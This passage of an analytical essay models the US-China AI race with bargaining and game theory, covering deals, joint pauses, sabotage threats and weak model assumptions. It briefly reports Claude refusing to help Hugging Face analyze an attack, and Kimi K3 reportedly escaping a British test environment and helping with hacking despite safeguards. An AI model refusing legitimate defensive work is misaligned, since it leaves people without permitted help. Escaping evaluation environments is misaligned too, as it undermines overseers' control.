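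These results depend on the assumption that extra capability is worth as much to a firm far ahead as to one level with its rival. The market-sharing example in *Racing to Ruin* drops that assumption. A firm that already has most of the market gains less by going further, so if the follower stopped at a capability of 1, the leader would stop at about 2.3, whereas under the original assumption it could go as far as 3.5. Whether a follower content with cheap models encourages restraint therefore depends partly on how much American companies still gain by extending their lead.

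## What could a leader and a follower agree to?

So far, each side has held back only when restraint already suited it. Rivals can also bargain. One can offer the other something in return for holding back, or threaten it with something worse than holding back. Political scientists have mostly studied such bargains as an alternative to war, but their models apply to a race with few changes.

### Why a deal should exist

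Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, makes the general argument that a costly contest leaves room for a deal. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1. If state A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost A an amount a and B an amount b, both prefer peace when A gets a share between p − a and p + b. An explanation of a war therefore has to show what kept the two sides from a deal that was better for both, not just that each expected to gain from fighting.

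Fearon found two convincing explanations. One is that states have private information about their strength or resolve and reasons to bluff about it. The other is the commitment problem.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) uses a model in which fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize. For an AI race, d can be the chance that racing ends in a catastrophe that leaves nothing for anyone. Suppose d is 10 percent and the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. Racing is worth 0.72 of the prize to the leader (0.8 × 0.9) and 0.18 to the follower (0.2 × 0.9). Any deal that gives the leader between 0.72 and 0.82, and the follower the rest, is better for both than racing.

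A share of the prize could mean revenue, access to the best models or a say in how people use them. If "whoever wins AI wins", the prize may be indivisible, but Powell points out that the two sides could still agree to draw lots for it. If the leader had an 80 percent chance of winning the draw, it would be worth 0.8 of the prize to the leader and 0.2 to the follower, which is more than either side gets from racing. However, the loser of the draw could start racing anyway.

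### Why the deal may not last

Suppose the leader will be stronger in a year, with a 95 percent chance of winning. Racing would then be worth 0.855 to the leader, and it would refuse any smaller share. The follower would get at most 0.145, which is less than the 0.18 it can get by racing now. The follower therefore races now, although both sides would have preferred the original deal.

By Powell's condition, bargaining breaks down when the shift in the chance of winning, multiplied by 1 − d, is greater than d. Here that product is 0.135 and d is 0.1, so the deal fails. It would have survived if the leader's chance had risen no higher than about 91 percent. This calculation assumes that both sides care about the future almost as much as the present. A follower that discounted the future by 10 percent a year would accept the deal if it got about half of the benefits in the first year and 14.5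 percent of them in each later year.

This can happen even if neither side is greedy or dishonest. In Fearon's account, the side that is losing ground fully understands its rival. It fights to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an attack.

A deal can also fail if it helps the follower too much. If a slowdown raised the follower's chance of winning from 20 to 35 percent, the follower would demand at least 0.315. That would leave the leader with at most 0.685, and it would do better by racing at once. In this example, a lasting deal has to keep the follower's chance of winning between about 9 and 31 percent.

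These figures treat a catastrophe as no worse than losing. If it is worse than losing by an amount C for each side, the deal still holds after the leader's rise to 95 percent as long as C is above 0.175. At C = 1, the follower expects 0.08 from racing now and up to 0.245 from keeping the deal. The more both sides fear a catastrophe, the less the leader gains by threatening to race, so commitment is a much smaller problem for governments that take the danger seriously.

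### Sharing technology to keep the gap steady

A rising power can sometimes solve the problem by giving away part of its new strength. Fearon mentions that European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, so that nobody had a reason to attack. Stafford and Trager propose something similar for AI in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't building bombs.

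In the model, each period in which a side does research lowers its payoff by 1. Research may produce a discovery, and any discovery may turn out to be decisive. Research can also cause an accident that harms both sides. In the worked example, a discovery adds 0.9 per period to the leader's payoff if only the leader has it, and 0.45 per period to each side's payoff if both have it.

Under the deal, the follower stops doing research. Whenever the leader discovers something new, the leader gives the follower one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both race. The follower gets a growing stock of technology without having to develop it, and the leader is sure to reach the decisive system first. The deal also reduces accidents, because only one side does research and the follower receives only what the leader has already tested.

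Whether both sides accept a deal depends on how far the follower is behind. A follower close behind won't give up because it has a good chance of winning, and a leader far ahead won't give anything away because it has little to fear. There may be a gap in between at which both accept. In an example from Stafford and Trager, both accept only when the gap is two discoveries. The first two columns of results below come from Stafford and Trager, and the third combines those two.

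| Gap | Losing costs each side 4 per period | Losing costs each side 1 per period | Losing costs the leader 4 and the follower 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | Follower refuses | Leader refuses | Deal |
| 2 discoveries | Deal | Leader refuses | Deal |
| 3 or more | Leader refuses | Leader refuses | Leader refuses |

Higher stakes make a deal possible because a leader shares its discoveries only if it badly wants to avoid losing. When the harm from losing is just 1, the follower would give up the decisive system at any gap, but the leader would rather keep its discoveries to itself and risk losing.

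This pattern holds only when ordinary discoveries are worth a moderate amount. If they are worth little, a follower that is far enough behind gives up without being paid, as in the patent races. If they are worth a great deal, the leader and follower can't reach a deal, however large the gap between them.

In the third column, defeat matters less to the follower, as it might if the follower mainly wanted cheap, useful AI. That makes a deal easier, but the follower still has to be close enough to worry the leader. A Chinese government that cared only about adoption would therefore have a reason to support DeepSeek's attempt to reach the frontier, because the leader wouldn't offer China anything to stop racing if China weren't close behind.

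Stafford and Trager's bargain doesn't slow the leader down, except perhaps by removing a competitor. The leader goes on to build the decisive system, and the follower then suffers the consequences of losing. The follower also needs time to enjoy what it receives, so the bargain works only if the decisive discovery is fairly distant. A government that expected superintelligence within two years would have little reason to accept.

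The model for this bargain is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without them objected to a permanent division between haves and have-nots, and some of these countries were thought able to build a bomb within a decade. From the second half of 1967, the superpowers added articles promising help with peaceful nuclear technology, and the UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons today, but only nine have them.

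Historians disagree about how much the promise of civilian nuclear technology kept countries from building bombs, and alliances also restrained some of them. Some studies found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that the link is overstated, although he accepts that such programs make a country more capable of building a bomb. Offering technology in return for restraint is harder with AI, because the same chips can run models for customers one month and train a frontier model the next.

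### If both sides stop

The two sides could also agree to pause together. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models such an agreement when AI already does much of the research. The follower starts six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader. If the leader stopped alone, the follower would need 12 months to catch up.

In a joint pause, the leader has that same catch-up time to detect and respond to a secret advance by the follower. The less time the leader has, the more monitoring is needed to deter cheating. The agreement can hold as long as the burden of this monitoring doesn't exceed either side's gain from cooperating.

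The time available to respond to cheating shrinks even if nobody cheats, because both sides keep adding chips during the pause. A follower that started cheating later could therefore reach the frozen frontier in less time. In Gan's example, the agreement needs a response time of at least 6.9 months. The available time is initially 12 months but falls to 5.7 after two years, so the agreement can last only until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, while doubling the cost makes it impossible from the start.

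The AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China pause for five years, from 2035 to 2040. On Gan's numbers, monitoring would cover only about half of that period even if it were cheaper. The numbers describe a scenario and aren't estimates, but they suggest that a long pause would need to limit the growth of computing power as well as its use.

### What the leader could pay with

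A follower interested in cheap models might value several things the leader has. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, suggests attracting countries by offering them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

Companies such as DeepSeek, whose founder called computing power its biggest constraint, would value chips the most. Chips are also the concession most likely to help the follower catch up. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. The agreement requires at least 6.9 months, so it would fail if the leader equalized computing power in exchange for a pause.

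Fearon describes a similar problem with territory. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands near Leningrad, partly because it feared that Stalin would use the advantage to demand more. The two countries then fought a war that both had wanted to avoid. But Powell finds that concessions that strengthen a rival cause a breakdown only if a single concession shifts the chance of winning by at least d/(1 − d), or about 11 percentage points when d is 10 percent. The leader could therefore deliver chips in small batches and stop if the follower used them to train frontier models. It could also rent out computing power that inspectors can monitor, although the follower would then risk losing access.

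American chips might tempt the Chinese government less than they tempt Chinese companies. The government limited imports of Nvidia's H200 to protect domestic chipmakers, and it might see a large supply of American chips as a way to keep China dependent.

Access to the American market would give Chinese companies revenue but not technology. As long as export controls limit what they can buy with the money, market access should do less than chips would to help them catch up. It would appeal more to Alibaba, which sells cloud services, than to DeepSeek, whose founder puts AGI ahead of profit.

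A leader that pays a follower to stop racing may later stop paying. While the follower does no research and receives no technology, the gap grows. Eventually the follower is too far behind to threaten anyone, and the leader has no reason to keep paying. A follower that sees this coming will return to the race before it is too late. The leader, expecting this, will stop paying even earlier, and in some versions of Stafford and Trager's model, each side plans to quit earlier and earlier until no deal is possible. Paying everything in advance doesn't help, because the follower can take the money and keep racing. Payments can work if discoveries come slowly, but in AI they have been coming quickly.

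Older models avoid this problem because they keep the follower close enough to resume its own frontier research. They also suit a follower whose business is selling good AI cheaply. If American companies handed over each model when it was seven months old, a follower that had stopped its frontier research would stay about seven months behind. The leader could instead let Chinese companies use the models without giving them the weights, but then it could cut off their access, and they would learn less that would help them resume research.

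Older models are valuable to the follower only to the extent that it can't get the same capabilities in other ways. As long as distillation is easy, Chinese companies already get some of those capabilities without giving up anything. If American defenses against copying work, the leader will have more to offer. Somebody would also have to compensate Anthropic and OpenAI, which still earn money from models that are a few months old.

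Safety methods are probably the easiest thing to share. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety and security even during the Cold War, as Ding (2024) recounts in *Keep your enemies safer*. Rendall and colleagues think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if other attempts at cooperation fail. In Gan's example, verified safety research on both sides makes the agreement last until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9, because it raises the value of cooperating and lowers the value of cheating. Sharing safety methods could help the follower catch up by saving it safety work, though in a close race it might have skipped that work anyway. The methods would also do little for the follower's sales, so they probably can't replace the other payments.

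### Should the follower stop first?

Some people who worry about superintelligence argue that the follower should pause without waiting for an offer. If the follower is going to lose anyway, they reason, it might as well give the leader time to work on safety and still win.

Suppose a mutual race carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and the follower has a 12 percent chance of winning if catastrophe is avoided. If the follower stops and the leader slows down to spend the extra time on safety, the risk falls to 5 percent. If the leader doesn't slow down, the risk stays at 15 percent. The follower values a safe win at 1, a safe loss at 0 and a catastrophe at −2. Racing gives it an expected value of 0.12 × 0.85 − 0.15 × 2, or −0.198. Stopping gives it −0.1 if the leader slows down and −0.3 if the leader doesn't, so it should stop if it thinks the leader is at least 51 percent likely to slow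 down. That threshold falls to about 10 percent if the follower mainly wants cheap models and values winning at only 0.2.

The argument works only if the follower accepts that it will probably lose and thinks that losing to the leader is much better than a catastrophe. A follower certain that the leader would slow down should stop only if its own chance of winning is below about 24 percent. If the follower expects a victorious leader to subjugate it, and considers that as bad as a catastrophe, it should race however small its chance of winning is. The leader must be able to see that the follower has stopped, and needs a large enough lead to slow down and still win if the follower starts again.

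The American companies' race with each other is a serious difficulty. If every Chinese company stopped tomorrow, OpenAI would still have Anthropic a few weeks or months behind it, and the danger might fall very little. A Chinese pause would help mainly by changing US policy. Politicians could no longer say that slowing American companies would hand victory to China, so it would be easier to pass a law that applied to all the American companies.

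A follower that stops also loses the chance to trade its stopping for concessions the leader might have made. It can limit this loss by keeping its chips and researchers ready to resume, much as a leader must when it pauses alone. But a company that has only sold cheap models does little to reassure the leader by promising not to build a superintelligence. A pause is most reassuring when the follower seemed to be trying to win, but such a follower has the least reason to pause.

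A leader could race harder to make the follower's position hopeless, hoping the follower would then stop. If the follower didn't stop, the race would be more dangerous than before.

### Threatening sabotage

A country can threaten to damage a rival's AI projects instead of paying the rival to hold back. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) argues that a state which tried to seize a decisive lead in AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They might begin with cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, attack data centers physically. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither of two nuclear powers attacks because the other would destroy it in return.

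A threat of sabotage could save the deal in the bargaining example. The follower expected the leader's chance of winning to rise to 95 percent, and expected the leader to demand better terms as a result. If the follower would respond to a renewed race with sabotage that has an even chance of bringing the leader back to 80 percent, the leader's chance would average 87.5 percent, and racing would be worth about 0.79 to the leader. The leader could then accept a deal that left the follower up to 0.21, which is more than the 0.18 the follower gets by racing now. Unlike the threat to resume research, the threat of sabotage doesn't necessarily weaken as the follower falls further behind.

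But sabotage can also undermine a deal if it works much better for whoever strikes first. Suppose the leader has an 86 percent chance of winning if it attacks first and a 74 percent chance if the follower does. The leader needs a share of at least 0.774 to refrain from attacking. The follower, which would win 26 percent of the time by attacking first, needs at least 0.234. These shares add up to more than the whole prize, so each side has a reason to attack before the other does. With d at 10 percent, this happens whenever the advantage of striking first is more than about 11 percentage points.

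Fearon thought that advantages large enough to cause a war on their own were rare, and that smaller ones mostly made other problems worse by leaving less room for a bargain. If sabotage could lead to a nuclear war, d would be much larger, leaving more room for a bargain. The threat of sabotage would also be harder to believe, because the follower would be risking its own destruction to delay a training run.

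Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence soon after the proposal appeared. Nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. A country that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival succeeds, and it may not know how close the rival is. Sabotage may achieve nothing if it comes too late, or start a conflict over a routine training run if it comes too early.

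Sabotage also works better against some advantages than others. An attack can destroy a data center but not researchers' knowledge of a better method. The leader also can't do much about a cheap model whose weights thousands of people have already downloaded, though it could still attack the cluster where the follower was training its next one. A follower content to sell such models would have little reason to risk a war over the frontier, unless it expected the leader's victory to threaten its survival.

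### How Chinese commentators see an American slowdown

Any offer from Washington would reach people who already suspect that pacing is meant to hold China back. Two days after the Chinese foreign ministry responded to Amodei's proposal, Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, collected the views of Chinese experts for Global Times. They thought that American executives who wanted to slow down and officials who refused to were both trying to hold China back. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, didn't expect any company to slow down. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," he said. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the appeal to safety a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments hadn't given them an overwhelming lead.

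Global Times chooses which experts to quote, and their suspicions aren't the Chinese government's negotiating position. The foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, criticized "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" but called for countries to develop AI together. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. According to NIPP, an American think tank, his proposals included technology sharing, the same kind of incentive that Stafford and Trager recommend, but Li didn't offer to give up frontier research in return.

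The suspicion also has a basis in American proposals. Amodei asked for a slowdown together with stricter export controls and action against distillation. To Beijing, this combination looks like the deal that fails in Powell's model, because China would hold back now and American controls would leave it in a weaker position when the two sides next negotiated. The Chinese government would therefore have grounds to refuse even if it believed everything Amodei wrote about safety.

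The United States could answer this objection by offering terms that kept the gap roughly constant. It might, for instance, tie the strictness of export controls to verified restraint by Chinese companies, or promise access to older models while the restraint lasted. Many American politicians would find such terms hard to accept. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium because it would cost the United States its edge over China, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said staying ahead was important. If the United States insists on widening its lead and China insists on narrowing it, neither can accept an agreement that keeps the gap constant.

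## Where do the models' assumptions fail?

Many of the models' omissions so far have been harmless or easy to correct. Six assumptions are more serious because dropping them can change whether, when, or for how long a side should pause.

### One finish line

Armstrong and colleagues, Tan, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* assume that an AI race, like a patent race, ends when one side wins, and that being first can be worth far more than being second. In the strongest version of this assumption, the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could dominate the world.

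In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in AI would let one side dominate its rivals. A side whose AI is at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. They also doubt that a determined rival would fall 15 levels behind. Adding computing power and data brings diminishing returns, so advancing the frontier is harder than catching up. A rival can also steal models. AI companies are at about level two or three on a five-level security scale, and only the top level would keep out the best-equipped government hackers. If theft failed, the rival could still try sabotage. Graylin points out in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that even the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years.

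Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that losing AI to China would be the end, because a Chinese superintelligence could destroy American cyber and nuclear capabilities. In an interview for *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said that people who work on nuclear security find this very hard to believe.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show how the doubt affects a prisoner's dilemma. The first three rows are their payoffs for one side, and the last row is an invented extension.

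| | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing is more dangerous than people think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not bring domination | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Losing may not bring subjugation | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |

The two philosophers conclude from the third row that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is a smaller change than it sounds, because racing is still as good as holding back against a restrained rival and better against a racing one, so a side with any doubt about its rival's restraint should race. But the third row adjusts only the winner's payoff for the doubt that winning brings dominance. If the winner can't dominate anybody, the loser is also better off, as the philosophers say in a footnote. With a payoff of 1.5 for the loser, holding back is never worse than racing, and it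 is better if the rival races.

The best reply is that self-improving AI could create a finish line. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI takes over AI research. If AI advances by half a level a month, a seven-month lead is 3.5 levels. If it advanced a little more than four times as fast, the same seven-month lead would be 15 levels.

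Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that a decisive advantage requires somebody to control the AI, and that control is most likely to fail when progress is that fast. This is a good reason to stay out of such a race, but it won't persuade a government that trusts its own engineers to keep control, because that government will still think the race is worth winning. Their doubts about decisive advantage are therefore convincing at the current pace of progress, but less so if research becomes largely automated.

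If there is no decisive prize, the winner's advantage, W, is smaller. In Roussel and colleagues' main example, when W is halved, the value of C at which the leader should pause while the follower races falls from 1.35 to about 0.18. The leader would still give up some of the profit from being ahead.

### Danger only at the frontier

Armstrong and colleagues, like Roussel and colleagues, assume that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, the danger depends on the most capable firm. In all of these models, a cheap AI system some months behind the leader therefore does no harm.

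Kimi K3 is such a model. A joint British and American assessment, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), tested it on 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs programs on web pages. Kimi scored 32.2 percent and the leading American models scored 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models gained full control in 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps and finished once in ten attempts.

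That is well short of the frontier, but the testers concluded that Kimi could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. Its safeguards didn't stop it from helping. Frontier Security, an American security company, said Kimi had also escaped from a British government test environment (The Straits Times, *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*).

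Moonshot has published Kimi's weights and can't take them back. thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2* notes that an open-weight model can't have a kill switch, and that a bill in Congress to require kill switches exempts such models. According to Semafor's *It’s time to learn to live with open-source AI*, users can strip out the safeguards and a ban would be futile, though today's Chinese models don't seem capable of much damage. That may change soon. Anthropic's Claude Mythos is so good at hacking that the White House started vetting frontier models before release. A co-founder of Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, predicted in June that China would have a model equal to Mythos by the end of the year. An American think tank expected one by February 2027, according to ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*.

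Open models help defenders too. According to The Tribune's *AI debate over humanity's future*, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company asked Claude to help analyze the attack. Claude refused, apparently because its safety rules couldn't distinguish studying a hack from committing one, so Hugging Face used a Chinese model instead. The attackers were closed American models. One incident can't show whether open models help defenders more than attackers, but it does show that restricting open models can deprive defenders of a useful tool.

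Misuse of cheap models limits what a pause can achieve, but it doesn't necessarily change when the leader should pause. Suppose misuse has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe whether or not the leader pauses. It then reduces the value of both choices in the same way, so the C at which the leader should pause stays the same. If loss of control at the frontier adds a separate 15 percent risk, a perfect pause lowers the total risk from about 19 percent to 5 percent.

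A pause can also slow the spread of dangerous capabilities if the follower depends on the leader. In the gap model, the dependent follower's open models would reach today's frontier after 12 months instead of 7.

Defenders can now use closed models that are several months ahead of anything an attacker can download. A long pause at the frontier would erase that advantage. Limits on releasing weights could preserve it, but they would mainly burden the follower.

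### Aims that never change

All these models fix what each side wants at the start. Even in Powell's model, where power shifts, each side's preferences stay the same. The models therefore assume that a follower content with cheap AI systems today will stay content, however close it gets to the frontier.

Several Chinese companies already say they want AGI and are now discussing how to reach it. In November, Zhipu co-founder Tang Jie called recursive self-improvement a critical pathway to AGI, according to *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits* (Li, 2026). Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). In June, Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* reported that DeepSeek hoped to at least double the size of all its departments.

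So these companies may not need to change their aims. They could act on them once the frontier was close enough, or once they had the chips. Yao Shunyu of Tencent said in January that China's main bottlenecks were chip production, especially lithography (printing circuits onto chips), and software, and that solving them would be "a huge help" (ChinaTalk, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026).

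In the gap model, a leader at half speed could apparently stay at least two months ahead of the dependent follower indefinitely. But when the gap reaches three months, the follower might decide that the frontier is within reach and move chips from serving customers to training, which would double its speed from 0.3 to 0.6.

| Time at half speed | Lead if the follower's aims stay fixed | Lead if it turns to the frontier at three months |
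|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.5 months | 3.5 months |
| 2 years | 2.5 months | 0.8 months |
| 2.5 years | 2.2 months | None |

The first year looks the same in both columns, so the size of the gap would give a leader no warning. If a leader planned to spend four years at half speed and the follower changed its aims, the follower would overtake it well before the four years were up. If the leader stopped completely, the gap would take about five months to shrink to three months, so a pause of three or four months would probably end before the follower had a reason to change course.

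If a pause doesn't change when new chips arrive, a short pause makes more sense before they arrive than afterwards. A follower whose own speed rises to 0.6 ends up four months behind a full-speed leader instead of seven. Alexander's Plan C, in which careful companies save their lead for a late pause, would then leave them with a smaller lead when they pause.

More chips might help the follower less than these numbers imply. Yao also said that Chinese researchers quickly reproduce an approach once somebody has shown that it works, but that too few of them take very risky bets. If he is right, a follower that caught up with a leader that had stopped advancing might struggle to go further. But the leader would be relying on a habit of Chinese research culture, and Chinese researchers would have a strong reason to change it if American progress stopped.

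### Each side as a single player

Roussel and colleagues, Abraham and colleagues, Tan, and Stafford and Trager all treat the United States and China as one player each. Fudenberg and Koh model firms, but they include only two and no government.

The official Chinese slogan is that the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, calls the result "managed pluralism". The state plans energy, data centers and chips, while provinces and cities compete for talent and companies compete with each other. According to Graylin, Alibaba published its model weights to sell cloud services, DeepSeek to attract researchers and MiniMax to win developers, not as part of a national plan. Graylin adds that neither government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before January 2025, so Beijing could hardly have promised to restrain that work.

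Ministries have interests of their own. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* imagines Zhipu building a model that can hack as well as Mythos. In one scenario, the security ministry uses the model to find weaknesses abroad, regulators keep evaluating it because no official wants to be held responsible for releasing it, and the company just wants to sell it. The scenario is fictional, but all three motives are plausible, and none of them is concern about losing control of AI.

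Americans are divided as well. The heads of the leading companies called for slower progress, and the president refused. In one poll, 64 percent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was shown to be safe and controllable. Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a ban with 20-year prison sentences, according to Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*. In July, members of Congress introduced the kill-switch bill a day after the secretary of state reportedly told diplomats to play down talk of an American kill switch. A Chinese negotiator would have to guess which of these people would be making policy in three years.

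Suppose an agreement fails if any of a country's five leading companies breaks it, and each has a 90 percent chance of complying. The chance that all five comply is only 59 percent. In the stag hunt with C at 12, the other side still holds back, because it needs to be only 50 percent sure of compliance. With C at 10, it needs to be 80 percent sure, so it races, even if the government that signed the agreement was sincere.

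This calculation treats the companies as independent, but good enforcement would make them comply together. Both governments have shown that they can stop a company. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that Chinese companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote rules for them. The US government used export controls to take Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline for a time. Both cases involved a product that was about to be released or was already on sale. Stopping an unannounced training run would be harder.

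Internal division therefore makes a promise to pause less believable, which is a reason to prefer laws with inspections to statements by leaders. It also makes the rival less certain to race regardless of what the other side does. If some people in Beijing would rather use the chips in factories, their argument would be stronger if the United States paused than if it sprinted.

### The same view of the danger

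In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms face the same hazard and agree about it. Roussel and colleagues point out that states act on the cost they perceive, but their model gives both states the same cost, C.

Official language in the autumn of 2026 suggested that China, the follower, was more worried than the leader. On November 16 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published 青原 (2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*. The essay describes signs that frontier models are already escaping human constraints, and adds that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that people didn't intend and might even threaten human survival. Two months earlier, Trump had called the claim that AI is going to take over the world a "Hoax", in a post reproduced in The Poke's *Donald Trump said that the only control needed over AI* (2026). He wrote the same day that the only guardrail AI needed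 was a strong and smart president.

Chinese officials have expressed concerns similar to the essay's. In July Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control". In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations said that people must be able to press the stop button at critical moments. Both statements appear in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI campaigns against superintelligence and was looking for encouraging quotations.

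There are good reasons to discount the difference. 青原 places loss of control in a long list of dangers, alongside faked recordings of politicians, AI attacks on cities' water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. 青原 also blames unilateral export controls for the loss of trust between the great powers, and jacquesthibs notes that the essay doesn't call for slowing down. Some readers may also take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. A country that is behind has another reason to stress the danger, because it would lose less from a joint halt than the leader would.

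The tests that Chinese regulators require are better evidence of what the government fears than its officials' writings. Companies must run these tests before releasing a model, and Sheehan says the overwhelming majority of the time goes into checking political and social content. One would expect a different emphasis from a government whose main fear was losing control of AI. The companies may worry even less. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Chinese labs see the Americans as dealing with the hard problems of alignment and security, and think they can build on that work.

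Trump's position has also changed. After meeting Xi in November, he said the two countries would agree on "joint guardrails", but he did not explain what these would be.

We can see why the difference matters by giving each side its own C in Roussel and colleagues' model, with the gap at 0.2 and the other numbers as before.

| | Follower's C is 1 | Follower's C is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader's C is 1** | Both race | Stag hunt |
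| **Leader's C is 10** | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |

If neither side is very afraid, both race. If only the follower is frightened, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which the leader would pause if it trusted the follower to do the same. If only the leader is frightened, it pauses alone, which is what Amodei's American critics fear. The stag hunt depends on the model's generous assumption about a joint pause. If a pause really stopped the race, a leader with so little fear would refuse it.

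Most American debate concerns the case where only the leader is afraid. If Chinese official language is sincere and Trump's September posts reflect American policy, the case where only the follower is afraid is more relevant. The American government would then have to be persuaded of the danger before reassuring it about China's intentions would do much good.

### Capability as one number

Armstrong et al., Emery-Xu et al., and Roussel et al. measure each side's capability on one scale, with the leader ahead by Δ. One scale works only if the same side is ahead in everything that matters.

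China trails on most tests of reasoning, but it leads in areas besides price. It accounts for 54 percent of the world's industrial robot installations, according to Graylin. Rankings can differ even within a single skill. 周 (2026) reports in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a test of reasoning about software flaws. A few weeks earlier, the previous version, GLM-5.2, had scored 24.4 percent on the Chrome test, less than a third of the leading American models' scores.

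The two sides may not agree on how to measure who is ahead. Zilan Qian, quoted by Thompson, writes that Chinese researchers tend to expect AGI to emerge through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans expect a sudden explosion driven by software. Each view matches its country's strengths. If the Chinese view is right, the country with the best chatbot isn't necessarily ahead.

For military purposes, the models an army uses matter more than the models a laboratory has built. The American military can take more than a year to certify a model for classified work. Graylin cites reports that it used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then 20 months old, to plan operations against Iran. He says Chinese agencies have far fewer such delays, but he gives no figures.

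Suppose American forces always use models that are 20 months old, while Chinese forces need only six months to put a model into service. If Chinese companies are seven months behind the frontier, Chinese forces would use models 13 months behind it, which would still put them seven months ahead of American forces.

A six-month American pause would then have no effect on American forces for 20 months, because existing models would still be going through certification. If the military shortened certification by six months in the meantime, its forces would still get new models on the original schedule. This makes the military case against a short pause weaker than it sounds in statements about winning.

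Hacking is probably an exception, because an intelligence agency might use a new model within days and the best models are clearly ahead in this area. A single scale would also make more sense if better reasoning soon improved everything else. An AI that could design robots and run factories might turn a lead in software into a lead in hardware, although building the factories would still take time. How much a pause puts at risk therefore depends on how quickly the leader could turn its lead in reasoning into a lead in the things China is already good at.

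Several of these failures make a short pause easier to defend, while others limit what a pause can achieve or how long it can last.

| Assumption | How it fails | Effect on the case for pausing |
|---|---|---|
| There is one decisive prize | A small lead may not bring domination, unless self-improving AI enlarges it | Stronger at present speeds, weaker if AI research becomes automatic |
| Only the frontier is dangerous | Open-weight models spread hacking skills that nobody can recall | A pause still helps but leaves misuse largely in place, so it needs rules on releases too |
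| Aims are fixed | The follower may turn to the frontier when it comes within reach or when chips arrive | Stronger for a short pause soon, weaker for a long one |
| Each side is one player | Companies, ministries and voters want different things | A promised pause is less believable, and enforceable law matters more |
| Both sides see the same danger | Official statements, tests and company plans point to different levels of concern | Depends on who is afraid: a worried follower makes a joint pause possible, while a worried leader may pause alone |
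| Capability is one number | The follower can lead in price, robots or putting models to use | Stronger for a short pause where use matters most, weaker for hacking |
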